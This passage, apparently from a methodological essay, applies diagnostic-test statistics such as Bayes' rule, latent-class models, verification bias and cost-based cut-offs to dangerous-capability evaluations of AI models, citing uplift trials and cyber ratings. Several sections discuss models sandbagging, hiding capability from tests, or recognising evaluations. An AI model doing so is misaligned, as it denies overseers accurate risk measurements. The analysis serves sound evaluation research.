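The nine successes do provide some evidence about the models' effect. If the models made no difference, the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the model group is about 25%. If the models doubled the odds of success, it is about 10%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling is therefore about 0.4, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should still give a doubling a 30% chance. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.16 and the chance is 14%. Active Site, which ran the trial, reaches a similarly modest conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,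 claiming "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The participants also got less from the models than a determined attacker might. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, although all of them had received four hours of training in using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Some failures came from the models' advice and may not recur with newer models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only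 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so handling the equipment may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. However, the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the lab work, in which case fewer than 41% would have succeeded if everyone had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial can't rule out that those models would help novices.

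The trial doesn't confirm the flag either. Its interval includes no effect, and even the central estimate of 1.42 may be too small to count as a severe increase in risk. Nobody has established how much novice success in a laboratory adds to the expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt, in which forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold improvement. The trial provides no way to check this judgment about harm.

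A different standard can reverse the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, either with models from the same period or with the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this standard overlaps heavily with the tests it might be used to check, because the problems came from benchmarks, several of which evaluators also give to models directly. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. A model that answers a benchmark's questions correctly will usually help a person answer them too.

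The laboratory trial measured something closer to the harm, but it produced one result for a whole set of models because participants could switch between them. Even a decisive result would have given an evaluator only one reference point for checking the biology tests, and estimating error rates requires many.

### Two imperfect tests

When the true answers are unknown, statisticians can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement between them. Hui and Walter published this method in 1980, and it is common in veterinary medicine. The method treats true status as a hidden category, or latent class, and infers that status along with the error rates.

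The method needs two groups of subjects. For two tests in two groups there are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the base rate in each group. Every subject falls into one of four categories, depending on whether both tests flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, and two groups supply the six that the calculation needs. With π for the base rate, the share that both tests flag is

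$$\pi\,\text{Se}_1\text{Se}_2+(1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp}_1)(1-\text{Sp}_2),$$

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The other shares follow in the same way.

The algebra is short if the two tests are equally accurate. Let s be their sensitivity, f their false-alarm rate, F the share of a group that either test flags on its own, and B the share that both flag. Then F = πs + (1 − π)f and B = πs² + (1 − π)f², and eliminating π gives

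$$B=(s+f)F-sf.$$

Suppose each test flags 26% of the models in an older group (F), and both flag 17% (B). In a newer group, each test flags 50% and both flag 41%. B and F each rise by 24 points between the groups, so s + f = 1. Putting the older group's figures into the equation gives sf = 0.26 − 0.17 = 0.09. The sensitivity is therefore 90%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the base rates are 20% and 50%, all calculated without knowing any model's true status. The equations also have the reverse solution, a sensitivity of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 90%, which would mean that the tests mostly flag the wrong models.

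*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the method's three assumptions. First, the base rates must differ between the groups, because otherwise both groups would give the same point on the line and nobody could calculate its slope. Second, each test must be equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful if newer models are better at recognising that they are being evaluated. Finally, among models with the same true status, an error by one test must not make an error by the other more likely.

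Capability tests are very likely to break this last assumption. The counts in the example could also come from groups with base rates of 25% and 62.5%, if a fifth of the capable models hide their ability and score like models without it on both tests. The tests' real sensitivity would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Hui and Walter's method would still report 90%, because it would count the models that hide their ability as not capable. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so collecting more data wouldn't help tell them apart.

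Analysts can add terms that allow errors to coincide, but each term is another unknown. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, on tests for the virus that causes COVID-19, used three groups of people, which gave nine numbers for estimating seven unknowns. Adding two terms for shared errors raised the unknowns to nine. With only two groups, there would be six numbers for eight unknowns, including the two shared-error terms, so the analyst would need outside information to estimate them all.

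Choosing tests that work in different ways makes shared errors less likely. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a disease of sheep and goats, assumes that two antibody tests may err together because both measure the same biological process. It treats them as independent of tests that detect the bacterium itself. Two sets of biology questions run in the same harness could likewise share errors. A question set and a laboratory trial have less in common, although a model could deliberately underperform on both.

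The method also needs far more subjects than there are AI models available to test. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points would take about 50,000 cattle samples. In the example above, the calculation depends entirely on a 24-point difference in how often a test flags the two groups. With 20 models in each group, that difference would have a standard error of about 15 points.

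### When only flagged models get a second test

Evaluators run their most expensive checks on the models that worry them, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro. This makes sense for safety, but it distorts any error rates calculated from the results, a problem known as verification bias.

Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, the test flags 260 and clears 740. Suppose the evaluator also has a perfect but expensive second test, and applies it to every flagged model and a random tenth of the cleared models.

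| | Flagged, then checked | Cleared, then checked |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 180 | 2 |
| Not capable | 80 | 72 |

Among the models that received the second test, the first test had flagged 180 of the 182 capable models and cleared 72 of the 152 others. These counts give an apparent sensitivity of 99% and an apparent specificity of 47%, but the true values are both 90%. If the evaluator had given the second test only to flagged models, the first test's apparent sensitivity would have been 100% and its apparent specificity 0%.

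The evaluator can correct for this by counting each checked model from the cleared group ten times, because it stands for ten models. This restores the 20 misses and the 720 correct clear results. The correction works only if the evaluator chose the checked models at random from the cleared group. The sensitivity estimate also remains uncertain because it rests on two observed misses, and with ordinary sampling error the true value could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

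In practice, cleared models may get no second test. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial because of their strong scores on biology benchmarks, so an evaluator could learn only about false alarms from it. Nobody ran a parallel trial with models that had scored badly, and nobody knows whether one of them would have helped novices just as much.

### How many reference models it takes

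Suppose an evaluator finds 20 independent reference models that lack a dangerous ability, and the test clears all of them. The zero-success formula, with models in place of trials, gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate at 95% confidence.

| Reference models tested, with no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate left open | Specificity supported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
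| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 149 | 2% | 98% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

In the trial game, the blue team judged all three benign models correctly, a result that falls in the top row. To claim 98% specificity, an evaluator needs 149 reference models with no false positives, or 236 with one.

Estimating sensitivity requires a separate set of capable reference models, and the same arithmetic applies. If the test makes no errors on 20 models of each kind, the evaluator can claim with about 90% confidence that it gets at least 86.1% of both kinds right. If both rates are as low as 86.1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 6 and a clear result has a likelihood ratio of about a sixth, whereas the perfect score taken at face value would make every result certain.

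Few developers could assemble even 20 independent models near a dangerous threshold. METR's comparison of safety policies covered twelve companies, and all the models in the laboratory trial came from three companies. Successive models from one company often share training data and methods, and both sandbaggers in the final game started from the same Llama model.

Related reference models provide less evidence than independent ones, just as related trials do. If 20 reference models come from five families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 20 models are then worth about eight independent ones, and the highest false-alarm rate that the results don't rule out rises from 13.9% to about 31%. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and an evaluator would need several models from each of many families to estimate it. A developer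 could more easily produce a hundred password-locked copies of one model, but they would count as only one model if the test treats them all alike.

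## How the base rate changes what a result means

Even an evaluator who knows a test's exact error rates needs the base rate to work out how likely it is that a flagged model has the dangerous capability. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, combines the two.

Let C mean that a model is capable, N that it is not, and F that the test flags it. The probability that a model is both capable and flagged equals P(F) × P(C | F), and it also equals P(C) × P(F | C). The same holds with N in place of C. Dividing the equation for C by the equation for N cancels P(F) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

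$$\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(N\mid F)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid N)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it is 9 for a flag and 1/9 for a clear result. The table applies the rule to 1,000 models at three base rates.

| Base rate | Odds before the test | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged model is capable | Misses | Correct clear results | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
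|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 540 | 40 | 93% | 60 | 360 | 14.3% |

When capable models are rare, most flags are false alarms, because the 10% of incapable models that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of capable models that are correctly flagged. When capable models are common, flags are nearly always right, but one in seven cleared models is capable.

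Breast cancer screening is a real example of the top row. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) cites American data in which radiologists had 90.6% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity, and 0.7% of cases were cancer. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cancer is about 9% after a positive reading and less than 0.1% after a negative one. Doctors still follow up the positive readings. Likewise, a positive result on a capability test can justify safeguards even if the model probably lacks the dangerous capability, provided that missing it would do enough harm.

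The base rate also determines which improvement to a test helps more. With a base rate of 2% and a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, raising specificity to 99% increases the chance that a flagged model is capable from 15.5% to 65%, while raising sensitivity to 99% increases it only to 17%. With a base rate of 60%, raising the same test's sensitivity to 99% cuts the chance that a cleared model is capable from 14.3% to 1.6%, while raising its specificity to 99% cuts it only to 13%.

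When the base rate is very low, a test needs to be more accurate than anyone is likely to demonstrate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. A test with 90% sensitivity would then need a specificity of 99.1%. To support that figure, an evaluator would need to test more than 300 independent reference models with no false alarms.

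### Where a base rate can come from

In the table, the base rate is a share of 1,000 models. A developer testing one new model has no such population, so the base rate is the probability that the model is capable, given everything the evaluator knows before the test.

The results of earlier models are an obvious starting point for estimating the base rate. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary capable model and one imaginary incapable model to the record. If none of the last five models was capable, the rule gives the next a 1/7 (14%) probability of being capable. The rule treats the models as interchangeable, so its estimate is too low when each model is better than the last. Those earlier results also usually came from similar tests. If a test missed a capable model, the mistake lowers the estimated base rate for its successor and makes a second false negative more believable.

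A trend takes improvement into account. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected the rise to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the lower of its two danger levels for cybersecurity. This planning assumption is not a probability. To get one, an evaluator also needs to know how far past models have deviated from the trend.

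Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that evaluators who rely heavily on past estimates may be too late in predicting when danger will suddenly start to rise faster.

General ability is another guide to the base rate, because a developer can measure it with ordinary benchmarks or an index that combines them. But a model's general ability doesn't always match its ability in a specific dangerous area. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says its GPT-6.1 Terra model performs on par with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, but recommends Astra for the most complex coding. An evaluator estimating Terra's hacking ability would set a higher base rate from the professional tasks than from the coding comparison.

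Experts can also forecast the base rate directly. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute greatly underestimated AI progress even though it had designed the test. This failure is a reason to check a forecaster's record before using their estimate, but not to dismiss expert forecasts altogether.

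### Two comparison classes for one model

Using earlier models to set a base rate requires deciding which ones to count. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution because every model belongs to many classes.

"Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two levels of cyber ability. A model at that level can, for example, plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before OpenAI tested Terra for Critical ability, one reasonable reference class was the earlier Terra models. None had reached Critical, because Astra became the first OpenAI model to do so in September 2026. Another was the GPT-6 generation, which included Astra.

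Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and that the Terra line suggests a base rate of 10% while the GPT-6 generation suggests 70%. The test and these figures are invented.

| Comparison class | Base rate | Chance of capability after a flag | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Terra models | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 generation | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| Equal weight to each | 40% | 86% | 7% |

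Suppose safeguards are justified when the chance that a model has the dangerous capability is above 10%. If the test flags the model, safeguards are justified whichever reference class the evaluator uses for the base rate. If the test does not flag it, whether they are justified depends on the reference class.

An evaluator who can't choose between the two classes should average their base rates before the test, as in the last row. Averaging the two probabilities calculated after a flag would give 73%, which is too low. A flag is more likely if the 70% base rate is right, so it is also evidence for the class with that rate.

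OpenAI concluded in October 2026 that Terra had reached Critical. It published the assessment in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which suggests that it also saw Astra as the natural comparison. Terra's generation was the better guide to its hacking ability, but a month later, judging a model by its generation would have misled an evaluator about AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. The best comparison class for a model may therefore depend on the capability being tested.

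### Why an unchanged test changes in meaning

Developers build each generation of frontier models to be more capable than the last, while the capability threshold stays fixed, so more of the new models exceed it.

Suppose a trend predicts that the next model will be 5 points below the threshold on some scale of ability, and past models have varied around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that the model is above the threshold is 16%. If each generation adds 5 points, the chance is 50% for the following model and 84% for the one after that. The table shows what a result from the same 90%/90% test would mean for each of these models.

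| Trend relative to the threshold | Base rate | Chance of capability after a flag | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points below | 16% | 63% | 2% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 points above | 84% | 98% | 37% |

A test result that finds no dangerous capability would have been good evidence that the first model was safe, but the same result leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the third model has the capability. A developer that keeps using the same test and the same rule for interpreting it will gradually accept more risk without deciding to.

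OpenAI's cyber ratings rose about as abruptly as in this example. It had rated no model Critical before September 2026, but by the end of November it had given that rating to Astra, Terra, both GPT-6.2 models and GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* describes GPT-6 Cyber as moving up from High. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished. If a cyber test cleared OpenAI's next flagship, an evaluator should first suspect the test.

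The base rate rises faster for some dangers than for others. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi notes that scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly with the new models. The fall made thezvi worry about sandbagging, though reportedly more because of a general concern than because of the scores. When the base rate is high, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability and stronger evidence that something went wrong in the test.

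### Accuracy depends on which models take the test

The tables so far hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. In reality all three change together, because a test makes most of its mistakes on models near the cut-off.

The table describes two invented generations of 100 models each, using the earlier test with a 50% cut-off and a 3-point error from prompt format. In this example, the capability threshold is also an average score of 50%.

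| Model's average over formats | Chance of a flag | Models in the older generation | Models in the newer generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2% | 60 | 10 |
| 48% | 25% | 20 | 30 |
| 52% | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| 56% | 98% | 5 | 40 |

The base rate rises from 20% to 60%. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% because more of the capable models are now far above the threshold and easy to detect. Specificity falls from 92% to 80% because most of the models that still lack the ability are now just below the threshold.

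An evaluator who updated the base rate but kept the old error rates would get the direction of the change right but overstate its size. They would calculate a 94% chance that a flagged model has the capability and a 24% chance that a cleared model does, while the correct figures for the newer generation are 87% and 16%.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports the same pattern in simulated medical tests. As a population's average moved up past a fixed threshold, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The paper also describes a hypothetical doctor using one test for bacterial infection in a population where 10% are infected. A positive result means a 78% chance of infection if the test's error rates come from a study comparing hospital patients who had clear infections with people who had none, but a 50% chance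 if they come from the general population.

Medical data partly support the simulations. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between a disease's prevalence and a test's accuracy. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Over a 40-point rise in prevalence, specificity would fall by 4 to 20 points, a range that includes the 12-point fall in the example.

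Sensitivity therefore has no single value until someone specifies the population, as *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* argues. This causes evaluators the most trouble when the information they use to set the base rate also affects the test's error rates. Suppose a new model's high general score persuades an evaluator to raise the base rate from 20% to 60%. Models with high general scores may also do well on the dangerous-capability test without having the dangerous ability. If the false-alarm rate among such models is 30% instead of 10%, and sensitivity is 95%, a flagged model has an 83% chance of having the ability, not the 93% in the first table.

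Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, describe this error in medicine. Doctors estimate the chance of a blood clot in the leg from symptoms such as swelling, then interpret an ultrasound using error rates that ignore those symptoms. But a severe clot causes more swelling and is also easier to see. If x stands for everything that went into the base rate, the correct calculation uses x throughout:

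$$P(C\mid F,x)=\frac{P(F\mid C,x)\,P(C\mid x)}{P(F\mid x)}.$$

For AI models, this means measuring error rates on reference models with similar general scores, but there may be only a few such models. An evaluator who has none can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible error rates and report the range of results.

### A model of detection past the threshold

Bova and colleagues describe mathematically how the chance of detection grows with a model's ability. They place danger on a single scale and imagine tests spread along it, where passing a test shows that a model has reached a certain level. The model fails every test above its true level and may or may not pass those below. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level the model demonstrates.

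Detecting that a model has crossed the threshold y* requires at least one success between y* and the model's true level, y_t. Divide that stretch into tiny steps of width du. Each step has a probability r(u) du of producing a success, where r(u) is the detection rate at level u. The chance that every step fails is the product of all the terms 1 − r(u) du, which approaches

$$F(y^*)=\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

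The chance of detection is 1 − F(y*). If the detection rate is a constant 0.5 per unit and the model is two units past the threshold, the integral is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

| Units past the threshold | Chance of detection at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 95% |

The first model to cross a threshold will often be only slightly past it, where the test is least informative. With a base rate of 60%, a negative result lowers the probability of capability only to 54% if any capable model would be half a unit past the threshold, but to 7% if it would be six units past.

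The formula also shows why evaluators need tests well above the threshold. Bova and colleagues simulate a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With a constant rate of 0.5, the evaluator has just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold, even when they reach the top of the scale. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%.

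This is theory, and the numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and found it difficult to infer a detection rate from either. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The formula assumes there are no false alarms, so any flag would be proof.

It also implies that a more able model is never harder to catch as long as the tests stay the same, but sandbagging could reverse that. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. If more able models also hide more of their ability, r would have to fall as the model's own ability rises, and sensitivity could decline while the base rate rises.

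### Fixing the base rate before the test

An evaluator who dislikes a flag can dismiss it by claiming that the base rate is low. With the 90%/90% test, a base rate below 1.2% puts the probability of danger after a flag below 10%. Evidence from a single model can't disprove such a claim. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. Staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive, often close to a deadline, and use their remaining effort to justify the dismissal. They may design new tests for that purpose, which distort the estimate of danger.

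Radar engineers have had a similar argument. Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calls the prior probability of a target "merely a guess" and recommends 50% when the operator knows nothing. Requiring 50% would stop evaluators from picking a convenient number, but they usually know something about the model. A 50% prior would give a small, old model a 90% chance of being capable after one flag. It would also understate the chance that a cleared third-generation model in the trend example is capable, putting it at 10% instead of 37%.

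Anyone who treats a flag from this test as probably right is assuming a base rate above 10%, even if they never state one. It is better to choose the base rate before the test. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which concerns students who copy answers from AI assistants, points out that the base rate affects only the interpretation of a flag. It doesn't change the cut-off or the error rates, so the evaluator can commit to a base rate before seeing the score. The paper gives its results for base rates of 1% and 5%. With the 90%/90% test, the chance of capability after a flag would be 8% and 32% respectively. Reporting both would show readers how much the result depends on the base rate.

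*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), on undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, recommends that a report state the prior assumptions, the evidence used, the missing evidence and the resulting probability. Bova and colleagues suggest that evaluators preregister new tests near the threshold, along with the results they would expect if current estimates of danger are accurate and if they are biased. If a fault is later found in the test, the evaluator can openly revise the error rates without changing the base rate.

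A developer who expects an unwelcome flag can still choose a low base rate in advance. Having an outside body set the base rate would reduce this temptation, and publishing it would let others check it against later results. The AI Security Institute's forecast about Zero Energy was useful in this way because it was specific enough that later results could show it was wrong.

The flags themselves also provide a check once there are enough models. With a base rate of 1.2%, the 90%/90% test should flag about 11% of models. If it flags four out of ten, the chance of that many under the claimed base rate is less than 2%, provided the test's errors on different models are independent. The base rate that best fits the flags is

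$$\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{0.4-0.1}{0.8}=37.5\%.$$

With only ten models, that estimate has a standard error of about 19 points. It is too rough to set the next model's base rate by itself, but it is strong evidence against a rate of 1.2%.

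## Choosing the cut-off

Bayes' rule turns a base rate and a test result into a probability that the model is capable. To decide whether that probability is high enough to justify safeguards, the evaluator has to compare the consequences of a miss with those of a false alarm.

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost L, and let p be the probability that the model is capable. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of pL. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − p. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

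$$pL > 1-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{1}{L} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the action probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. Of 21 models with exactly that probability, we would expect one to be capable. Leaving all 21 without safeguards would result in one miss, and putting safeguards on all of them would result in 20 false alarms, which is equally bad.

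Doctors reason this way about treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### When a fixed test can change the decision

With L = 20, safeguards make sense once the odds of capability exceed 1 to 20. A flag from the 90%/90% test multiplies the odds by 9, so safeguards make sense after a flag only if the prior odds were above 1 to 180, a base rate of about 0.6%. A result without a flag divides the odds by 9, so it brings them below 1 to 20 only if the prior odds were below 9 to 20, a base rate of 31%.

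Outside that range, the test result doesn't change the decision. At a base rate of 0.3%, even a flagged model doesn't need safeguards, and at 60%, even a cleared model needs them.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive both limits directly from the value of each outcome. If the test itself has a cost c, measured in false alarms, the limits become

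$$\pi_{\text{low}}=\frac{(1-\text{Sp})+c}{(1-\text{Sp})+\text{Se}\times L},\qquad \pi_{\text{high}}=\frac{\text{Sp}-c}{\text{Sp}+(1-\text{Se})\times L}.$$

A free test is worth running only for base rates between 0.6% and 31%. If the test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, that range narrows to between 1.1% and 27.6%. The lower limit nearly doubles because at very low base rates the test detects too few capable models to justify its cost.

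### Moving the cut-off

The evaluator doesn't have to accept 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that when a medical test gives a result on a continuous scale, doctors can choose the cut-off to suit their aims, such as limiting harm to health or saving money.

Suppose the scores of models that aren't capable follow a bell curve centred on 37.2, and the scores of capable models follow one centred on 62.8. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their averages are 2.56 standard deviations apart. A cut-off of 50, halfway between them, gives the 90%/90% test. The table shows the results for other cut-offs.

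| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61% | 1% | 13 |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 40 | 99% | 39% | 0.08 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 76% | 0.006 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It starts steep, because lowering a high cut-off catches many capable models and adds few false alarms, and then flattens. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio in the last column.

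The best cut-off is the one with the lowest expected cost per model, which is

$$\pi(1-\text{Se})L+(1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp}).$$

Lowering the cut-off by a tiny amount flags the models that had scored just below it. Each capable model among them saves L, and each of the others costs 1. Write f₁(x) for the height of the capable models' curve at score x and f₀(x) for the height of the other curve. Lowering the cut-off pays as long as πf₁(x)L is greater than (1 − π)f₀(x), so the evaluator should stop where

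$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi L}=\frac{1}{L\times\text{prior odds}}.$$

For mammography, Fan and colleagues express this rule as the slope of the ROC curve at its best point. Kaur derives the same expression differently, as the likelihood ratio that a run with no harmful outputs must reach before a developer can release a model.

For two bell curves with these averages and spreads, the rule simplifies to

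$$\text{best cut-off}=50-3.9\,\ln(L\times\text{prior odds}).$$

Doubling either L or the prior odds lowers the cut-off by 2.7 points. The table gives the results for L = 20.

| Base rate | L × prior odds | Best cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.41 | 53.5 | 82% | 95% |
| 20% | 5 | 43.7 | 97% | 74% |
| 60% | 30 | 36.7 | 99.5% | 48% |

At a base rate of 60%, the best cut-off is lower than the average score of a model that isn't capable, so the test wrongly flags just over half of those models. But a model that the test clears has only a 1.4% chance of being capable, compared with 14.3% under the fixed test, so the developer can safely release it without safeguards.

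That last cut-off depends on the lowest-scoring 0.5% of capable models, which nobody could measure with a few dozen reference models. It also assumes that capable models almost never score very badly. If 5% of them score like models that aren't capable, the likelihood ratio for a low score can't fall below 0.05, the same minimum as for a long run of failures. At a base rate of 20%, this lowers the best cut-off by less than a point, from 43.7 to 42.8. At 60%, the evaluator needs a ratio of 1/30 (0.033) or lower to leave off safeguards. No score can provide that, so every model should have them.

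### Rules that leave out the costs or the base rate

Many evaluators would like a rule that doesn't require L or a base rate. A popular one in medicine is to maximise Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950:

$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1.$$

The index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, so maximising it gives the best cut-off only if L times the prior odds equals 1. With L = 20, this happens at a base rate of 4.8%, which equals the action probability. In the example, the index always gives a cut-off of 50.

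Mammography happens to come close to this condition. Fan and colleagues use an estimate that American radiologists act as though finding a cancer were worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient. The estimate assumes that experienced radiologists already use the best cut-off. Cancer is present in 0.7% of cases, so the prior odds are about 1 to 142, and multiplying them by 162 gives 1.14. There is no reason to expect the same coincidence with AI models, where the base rate of dangerous capabilities can rise from one generation to the next.

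Another rule fixes the maximum miss rate. An evaluator who tolerates missing 5% of capable models would set the cut-off at 46.4, whatever the base rate. This gives a specificity of 82%. The next table compares the rules by their weighted errors per 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Rule | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 121 | 318 | 262 |
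| Youden's index | 138 | 480 | 1,240 |
| Miss at most 5% of capable models | 196 | 343 | 672 |
| Safeguards on every model | 980 | 800 | 400 |
| Safeguards on none | 400 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

At a base rate of 60%, using the cut-off set by either Youden's index or the 5% rule costs more than skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model.

The 5% rule implies a value for L that depends on the base rate. Its cut-off of 46.4 is the best choice if L is 124 at a base rate of 2%, 10 at 20%, or 1.7 at 60%. A regulator who keeps the permitted miss rate constant as models improve and the base rate rises is acting as though misses were becoming less serious.

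*Net benefit*, another measure from medicine, includes both the costs and the base rate:

$$\text{net benefit}=\pi\,\text{Se}-\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})}{L}.$$

Net benefit is the share of models that the test correctly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags divided by L. At a base rate of 20% and with L = 20, a cut-off of 50 gives 180 correct flags and 80 false alarms per 1,000 models, so the net benefit is 180 − 80/20, or 176 per 1,000. A cut-off of 43.7 gives a net benefit of 184 per 1,000. Maximising net benefit always leads to the same cut-off as minimising expected cost.

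It is practical because the evaluator doesn't have to count the misses. Fan and colleagues use a closely related measure because hospitals seldom follow up patients whose mammograms looked normal. Their measure requires only the share of patients called back and the share found to have cancer. An AI evaluator who investigates every flagged model but no cleared ones could compare two cut-offs on the same set of models in the same way, but wouldn't learn how many capable models both had missed.

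### Testing again before deciding

A model with a borderline score may be worth testing again before anyone decides. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) set out a rule with three options for doctors. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without further tests. Between the two, the doctor runs the test and acts on the result.

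An evaluator can apply the limits derived above for a fixed test after seeing the first score. Suppose the base rate is 20%, L is 20, and the second test is the 90%/90% test at a tenth of the cost of a false alarm. The second test is worth running when the probability of capability after the first test is between 1.1% and 27.6%, which corresponds to first scores between about 38 and 52.

| First score | Decision | Capable models (of 200) | Other models (of 800) |
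|---|---|---|---|
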